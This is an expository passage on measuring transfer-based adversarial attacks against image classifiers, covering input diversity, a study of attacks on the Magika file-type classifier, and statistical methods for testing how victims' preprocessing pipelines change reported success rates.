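In June 2026, researchers showed that leaving input diversity on by default, as attackers often do, can be a mistake. They ran MI-FGSM with and without input diversity from two ResNet-50 surrogates, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial images, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16 levels. The table shows the average transfer rates to four victims with different architectures.

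| Surrogate | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

An evaluator who used the second surrogate with the default setting would make the victims look about 10 points more robust than they are.

Even very little adversarial training produces this change. Among ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget, input diversity increased transfer to Swin by 13.0 points for the normally trained network. It reduced transfer by 5.5 points after training with a budget of half a level, and by 12.5 points at two levels. With a ViT as the victim, the reduction was clear only at two levels or more.

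The researchers attribute the reversal to noise in the gradient. In a normally trained network, small changes to the image change the gradient's direction a lot. Combining gradients from several resized copies cancels much of this noise, but it also shifts the direction away from the original image's gradient. An adversarially trained network already has a steady gradient, so combining copies still shifts the direction, with little noise reduction to make up for it.

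For the normally trained ResNet-50, averaging the gradients over 20 random resizes of each image cut the variance to about 6% of a single gradient's. Averaging lowered the variance for all six normally trained surrogates and raised it for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones, but it shifted the gradient's direction by a similar amount in both groups.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in this account. The attack draws one resize per step, so a measurement with 20 resizes doesn't describe it exactly. The ninth adversarially trained surrogate had noisy gradients and should have benefited from input diversity, but lost 6.6 points. A threshold the researchers derived from a mathematical model of the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for only two of seven new surrogates.

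A cruder rule did better. It switches input diversity off if the gradient barely turns when the image changes by up to one level. This rule was right for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. On CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, it was right for three of seven, but input diversity changed transfer there by at most 1.5 points.

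A further test separated the two parts of input diversity, resizing the image and shifting its position:

| Surrogates | Average effect of resizing | Average effect of shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | +4.4 points | +8.5 points |
| Adversarially trained | −9.7 points | −2.3 points |

For normal surrogates, shifting contributed about twice as much as resizing. This fits poorly with the idea that input diversity mainly prepares a perturbation for the victim's resize, since shifting an image does not prepare the perturbation for a new scale, though it might help against a different crop. The losses from adversarially trained surrogates are also hard to explain only by how well perturbations survive resizing, because optimizing a perturbation on resized images should not make it less able to withstand resizing.

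In these experiments, MI-FGSM fooled Swin 68.6% of the time in Torchattacks and 42.2% in TransferAttack with the same adversarially trained surrogate. The two libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and input preprocessing. The gap is more than twice the effect of input diversity, so attacks can be meaningfully compared only within one library and one set of settings.

### A file classifier that reads different bytes

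Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested a hidden pipeline more directly, outside image classification, in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They studied Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send an attachment to the right malware scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attacker changes a few of those bytes so that Magika misidentifies the file's type.

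Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time when computed on Magika itself. The transfer rate from one surrogate was 35% when the target had the same design and read the same bytes but had separately trained weights. Nasr and colleagues then changed which bytes the target read by moving the three segments and altering their lengths, while keeping the total at 1,536 bytes and hiding the new positions from the attacker. Transfer from a single surrogate fell significantly.

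In response, the attacker trained many surrogates, each with its own random choice of segments, and looked for changes that fooled them all. With up to 4,096 surrogates, success rose above 90%. An attacker could also send test files to the target, use its outputs to narrow down the likely positions, and reach a high success rate with fewer surrogates.

This isn't a same-weights control, because the surrogates and the target had different weights as well as different segments. As with input diversity, the recovery could have come from having more networks or more pipelines. Adding surrogates improved transfer even when they all read the same bytes as the target, so some of the gain came from having more networks. The result for the attacker who narrowed down the positions is better evidence that the pipeline mattered, since knowing more about it reduced the number of surrogates needed.

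The general strategy also applies to images. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's pipeline can prepare for many plausible ones, so secret preprocessing makes an attack harder without ruling it out. Image pipelines are probably easier to prepare for, because only a few resizes and crops are common and PyTorch publishes its own.

The size of the effect does not carry over to images. A byte outside Magika's segments has no influence, and moving a segment by a few hundred bytes can remove every change the attacker made. The nearest equivalent for images is the part of a perturbation outside the centre crop. Resizing usually weakens a perturbation without deleting it. The budgets also differ, because the Magika attack can change a few bytes by any amount, while an image attack changes nearly every pixel by a few levels. Image attackers rarely train thousands of networks, and usually apply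 random transformations to the inputs of one surrogate, which varies the pipeline but not the weights.

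## Measuring the pipeline's effect and judging a reported rate

A single transfer rate cannot show how much the victim's input pipeline contributed to it. To find out, an evaluator can test the same adversarial images several times and change one thing between tests.

### Five tests of the same images

The evaluator runs the attack once, stores the floating-point output, and makes every image file from that stored copy. Running the attack again for each test would add random variation. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), the input diversity study described in the previous section, repeated its attacks with fresh random resizes and found that the success rate on a single victim varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.1 percentage points. That is not much smaller than the 1.63 points that I-FGSM lost under official preprocessing in TA-Bench.

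The table lists the tests, with results from an invented experiment on 1,000 photographs.

| Test | Weights | Input | Successes (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surrogate | Stored array | 990 |
| 2 | Surrogate | Saved file, reloaded at the same size | 988 |
| 3 | Surrogate | Saved file, resized and cropped as the victim's pipeline does | 930 |
| 4 | Victim | Stored array | 400 |
| 5 | Victim | Saved file, through the victim's full pipeline | 360 |

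Tests 1 and 2 differ only in saving, which removes two successes. Resizing and cropping remove another 58 in test 3, the same-weights control. Successes drop from 990 in test 1 to 400 in test 4 because the weights change, since both networks receive the same array. Giving the victim files instead of arrays removes another 40.

In test 3, the surrogate must keep its own normalization constants and channel order, because its weights depend on them. With the victim's constants, the control would include a normalization error that neither model has in normal use. In test 4, if the victim needs a different image size, the evaluator has to resize the array, so the drop from test 1 includes the effect of that resize. Resizing the array in the same way for the surrogate makes the comparison fairer.

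The loss in the same-weights control is not a reliable estimate of the loss on the victim. An attack usually fools its surrogate by a wide margin and the victim by a narrow one, so the same damage to the perturbation can remove more successes on the victim. In the invented experiment, the pipeline removes 6% of the successes on the surrogate and 10% on the victim. It also helps to record each image's margin, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. If the typical margin falls from 12 to 5 between tests 2 and 3, the pipeline has weakened the perturbation, even if nearly every image still fools the surrogate.

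### Switching steps on singly and together

The difference between tests 4 and 5 combines the effects of saving, resizing and cropping. To separate them, the evaluator can test every combination of the three steps switched on or off, which makes eight tests. Wang, Li and colleagues changed one step at a time in their study of clean accuracy. They varied the resizing method while keeping the image decoder fixed, and varied the decoder while keeping the resizing method fixed. They also stored the results as arrays instead of JPEG files, which avoids a second round of compression.

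Cropping removes part of the photograph along with part of the perturbation, so the two effects are hard to separate. To measure only the loss of the perturbation, the evaluator can keep the image at full size and restore the original pixels in the border that the crop would remove. To test resizing alone, they can enlarge a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and skip the crop, since a ResNet-50 also accepts larger inputs.

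The separate losses need not add up to the combined loss. Suppose an image fools the victim by a margin of 10, and saving and resizing each reduce the margin by 6. The image still fools the victim after either step alone, but not after both. With a margin of 4, either step alone would make the attack fail, and adding the separate losses would count that failure twice.

*SysNoise* (2023) shows both patterns in clean accuracy on ImageNet. It tested networks after changes to the JPEG decoder, the resizing method, the colour conversion, the numerical precision and the size rounding in a pooling layer, if the network had one. The middle column below adds up the largest loss from each change alone.

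| Network | Sum of separate losses, in points | Loss with all changes together, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 9.97 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.81 | 4.97 |
| Swin-Tiny | 3.92 | 4.93 |

The combined loss is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses for MCUNet, a very small network, but less than the sum for ResNet-18 and more than the sum for Swin-Tiny. Some of these changes happen inside the network, so the figures don't predict how resizing and cropping will combine.

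Jiang and Chen's test of resizing and shifting, described in the previous section, used the same kind of design. With normally trained surrogates, the average transfer rate was 47.3% with neither step, 53.0% with resizing, 57.1% with shifting and 60.2% with both. Adding the two separate gains would predict 62.8%. The shortfall is the interaction:

$$(\text{both} - \text{resizing}) - (\text{shifting} - \text{neither}).$$

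Jiang and Chen estimated the effect at −2.65 points, with a 95% interval from −3.54 to −1.77, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They applied these steps during the attack, but the calculation is the same for steps in the victim's pipeline.

### Comparing results image by image

Tests 4 and 5 use the same 1,000 images, so the evaluator can count how many images had a different outcome in each. Suppose the invented experiment produced the following counts.

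| | Succeeds from a file | Fails from a file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds as a tensor | 310 | 90 | 400 |
| Fails as a tensor | 50 | 550 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The transfer rate falls only 4 points, from 40% to 36%, but the pipeline changes the outcome for 140 images. Of the 400 attacks that succeed without the pipeline, 90 (22.5%) fail as files, and 50 other images succeed only as files.

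McNemar's test uses just the images whose outcome changed. If the pipeline had no overall effect, losses and gains would be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(90-50)^2}{90+50}\approx 11.4.$$

A value this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments if the pipeline had no overall effect. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

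An evaluator who has only the two totals might treat them as results from separate sets of 1,000 images. The pooled success rate is 38%, and the usual test gives

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.36}{\sqrt{0.38\times 0.62\times(1/1000+1/1000)}}\approx 1.8.$$

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the evaluator would miss a clear effect. The calculation allows for one set of photographs being easier to attack than the other, but here both sets are the same. Readers can't run the paired test from the two rates alone, so evaluators should publish the four counts or the result for each image.

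With several victims or attacks, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the original set of images and recalculates the result. Whenever an image is drawn, all its outcomes must be included. This gives the uncertainty for the victims tested, but a claim about victims in general must also account for the choice of victims. Jiang and Chen resampled their four victims instead of the images and found an average loss from input diversity of 12.1 points with an adversarially trained surrogate, with an interval from 7.2 to 16.9.

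Testing many attacks on the same photographs also provides less evidence than testing the same number of independent attacks. Jiang and Chen estimate that their ten attacks provided only as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

### Allowing for errors on clean photographs

Clean photographs should also go through every test condition, because the pipeline alone can make the victim model mislabel them. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks, which work without access to the victim's internals. They note that evaluations of these attacks implicitly start from photographs the model labels correctly. The model may label a photograph correctly as a tensor but mislabel it after it has been saved as a file.

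Suppose the victim in the invented experiment classified all 1,000 clean photographs correctly as tensors but misclassifies 30 of them as files. Suppose also that 25 of those 30 are among the 50 apparent gains, and the other five are among the 310 images that succeed both ways. Leaving out all 30 gives these results:

| | All 1,000 photographs | The 970 classified correctly in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
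| Success as tensors | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| Success from files | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Attacks lost | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks gained | 50 | 25 |
| McNemar's statistic | 11.4 | 36.7 |

The loss grows from 4 points to 6.7 because errors caused by the pipeline had partly hidden how much it weakened the attack. The remaining 25 gains may be real, since resizing can move an adversarial image across a class boundary. Both rates use the same 970 photographs, so the comparison is fair, but excluding photographs that the pipeline disrupts may leave a set that is slightly harder to attack.

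If a paper gives only totals, readers can still make a rough correction. With E as the error rate under attack and C as the clean error rate in the same condition, the share of correctly classified photographs that the attack spoils is about

$$\frac{E-C}{1-C}.$$

The formula assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. If it sometimes does, the true share is higher. For the files in the example, the formula gives (0.36 − 0.03)/0.97, or 34.0%. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, PGD had a 21.2% success rate on a vision transformer with 94.7% clean accuracy, for which the formula gives 16.8%.

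The choice of photographs also affects comparisons between attacks. In Jiang and Chen's tests with an adversarially trained surrogate, input diversity reduced success on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, by 16.2 points over all photographs and by 19.0 points over those that ConvNeXt classified correctly.

An allowance for clean errors applies only to the victim it was measured on. In *SysNoise*, adversarially trained networks lost much more clean accuracy than normally trained ones when the decoder or resizing method changed. A pipeline mismatch could therefore inflate the transfer rate most on adversarially trained victims, which should be the hardest to attack.

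### When the ranking of attacks changes

A pipeline that affects attacks differently can change which one looks best. Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs and one victim.

| Attack | Successes as tensors | Successes from files |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, mostly fine patterns | 460 | 310 |
| Attack B, mostly coarse patterns | 410 | 380 |

Attack A is better for an attacker who can feed arrays into the network, but one who uploads files would do better with attack B. Someone who saw only tensor results would choose the wrong attack for uploads. Attack A loses 150 successes in the pipeline and attack B loses 30, so their losses differ by 12 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty in this difference, the evaluator can resample the photographs, keeping all four outcomes for each one together.

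No published transfer experiment appears to show two attacks swapping rank between tensor and file evaluation. The closest case is in *DMS*, where the ranking of two attacks depends on whether pixel values are truncated or rounded to whole numbers. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, DANAA, which targets the surrogate's internal features, averaged 79.45% over eight victims after truncation. SSA, which varies the image's frequencies during the attack, averaged 79.34%. With rounding, SSA led 79.74% to 79.24%. These gaps are at most half a point on 1,000 photographs, so the two attacks may be tied.

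Tests on the attacked network itself provide clearer cases. On CIFAR-100 images, *DMS* reports that Carlini-Wagner fooled Inception-v3 88.6% of the time after truncation, slightly more than SINI-FGSM, a momentum-based attack, at 87.2%. After rounding, Carlini-Wagner's success rate was only 24.1%, while SINI-FGSM's was still 85.2%.

Two attacks also swap ranks in *Walking on the Edge* when pixel values are whole instead of fractional. With fractional values, the L2 version of PGD needed smaller changes to the image on average than Carlini-Wagner, but it needed larger ones with whole values. PGD succeeded on 95% of images with fractional values and 100% with whole values. Because the averages cover only successful attacks, the extra images may account for part of the shift.

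Rounding can also reveal a difference between attacks whose success rates are nearly equal before rounding. In the same study, with 20 steps and fractional pixel values, DDN succeeded within a norm of 1 on 95% of images and boundary projection on 100%. With whole pixel values, DDN fell to 5%, while boundary projection fell only to 96%.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to rebuild the path from the attack's output to the victim's first layer. The entries below describe the invented experiment.

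| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Victim | torchvision ResNet-50, weights `IMAGENET1K_V1` |
| Budget | 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, applied to the 224-pixel image before saving |
| Measured change | At most 8 levels in the reloaded file, with the root-mean-square change also given |
| Rounding rule | To the nearest whole level, then clipped to 0–255 |
| File format | PNG, 8 bits per channel |
| Sizes | Attack and file at 224 × 224, resized to 256 × 256 for the victim |
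| Resizing filter | Bilinear with anti-aliasing, Pillow 11.0 |
| Crop | Central 224 × 224 |
| Normalization | Red-green-blue order, ImageNet mean and deviation, applied once inside the model |
| Clean accuracy | 100% as tensors and 97% from files, on 1,000 selected photographs |
| Paired result | Of 970 photographs, 305 succeed both ways, 90 only as tensors and 25 only from files |

A report should give the exact name of the weights, because the setting `DEFAULT`, which Wang and colleagues recommend, can refer to different weights in different versions of torchvision.

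The measured change is worth reporting alongside the budget because attacks that make larger changes within the same limit generally transfer better. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* notes that some papers do not specify whether these changes were measured on rounded images.

For a JPEG, the entry should name the decoder as well as the encoder settings listed earlier. Libraries calculate the inverse cosine transform differently, so the same JPEG can produce slightly different pixels. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow scored 76.4% when the test images were decoded with Pillow or OpenCV, but 75.3% when they were decoded with FFmpeg.

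### Which omissions matter most

The table lists common omissions roughly in order of how much damage they can do to a reported transfer rate.

| Missing detail | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy in the tested condition | Too high if the rate counts the victim's ordinary mistakes as successes |
| Scale of the budget | Too low if the code applied 8/255 to normalized values; too high if it applied 8 to values between −1 and 1 |
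| Normalization and channel order | Usually too high, because the victim fails on more clean photographs |
| Resizing and cropping | Usually too high for uploaded files if the test left them out; too low for attacks that resizing activates |
| File format | Often too high for a service that compresses uploads, if the test used tensors or PNG files |
| Rounding rule | Little error for attacks that use a budget of 8 or 16 levels; too high for smallest-change attacks tested without rounding |
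| Filter and library version | Either direction, usually by a small amount |

Leaving out the scale of the perturbation budget or the clean accuracy can undermine a paper's main conclusion. Leaving out the library version matters mainly when the paper ranks attacks that are only a point or two apart. Even a large error may leave a ranking intact if it affects every attack equally, but resizing and JPEG compression are unlikely to weaken fine and coarse perturbations by the same amount.

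### Warning signs in a results table

When weak and strong attacks succeed at nearly the same rate, most of the successes may be the victim's ordinary mistakes. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM fool the adversarially trained victim 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% of the time. On Inception-v3, the rates for the same attacks differ by up to 20 percentage points.

Their formula counts every error, so the adversarially trained victim may misclassify nearly 40% of the photographs without any attack. If its clean error rate were 39%, I-FGSM would have added less than one percentage point. The targeted results support this explanation, because all but one of the targeted attacks based on image transformations succeed at most 0.2% of the time on this victim, as expected if its ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen class.

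OPS, the exception among those targeted attacks, shows another warning sign. Its success rate is 36.3% to 70.0% on the five defended victims, but at most 34.3% on the seven undefended victims other than the surrogate. Defences should not make a targeted attack consistently easier, so the scores for the defended victims may count any misclassification as a success. Readers could check this in the code.

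An iterative attack with a budget of 16 levels should fool an undefended surrogate almost every time, as I-FGSM does in this benchmark. A much lower rate in the surrogate's own column suggests that the budget, normalization or saving step was wrong, or that the attack stopped early. Rates near 100% on every victim are equally suspicious, because blank or very dark images also produce them. A high rate that barely changes with the budget can also come from errors on clean images.

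When attacks transfer to one victim much less often than to the others, readers should check whether it also has a different image size, normalization or source library. The victim may be more robust, but its pipeline could also explain the result. If the code is available, a quick first test is to run clean photographs through that victim. If its clean accuracy matches the published figure, the next step is to run the surrogate with the victim's resize and crop.
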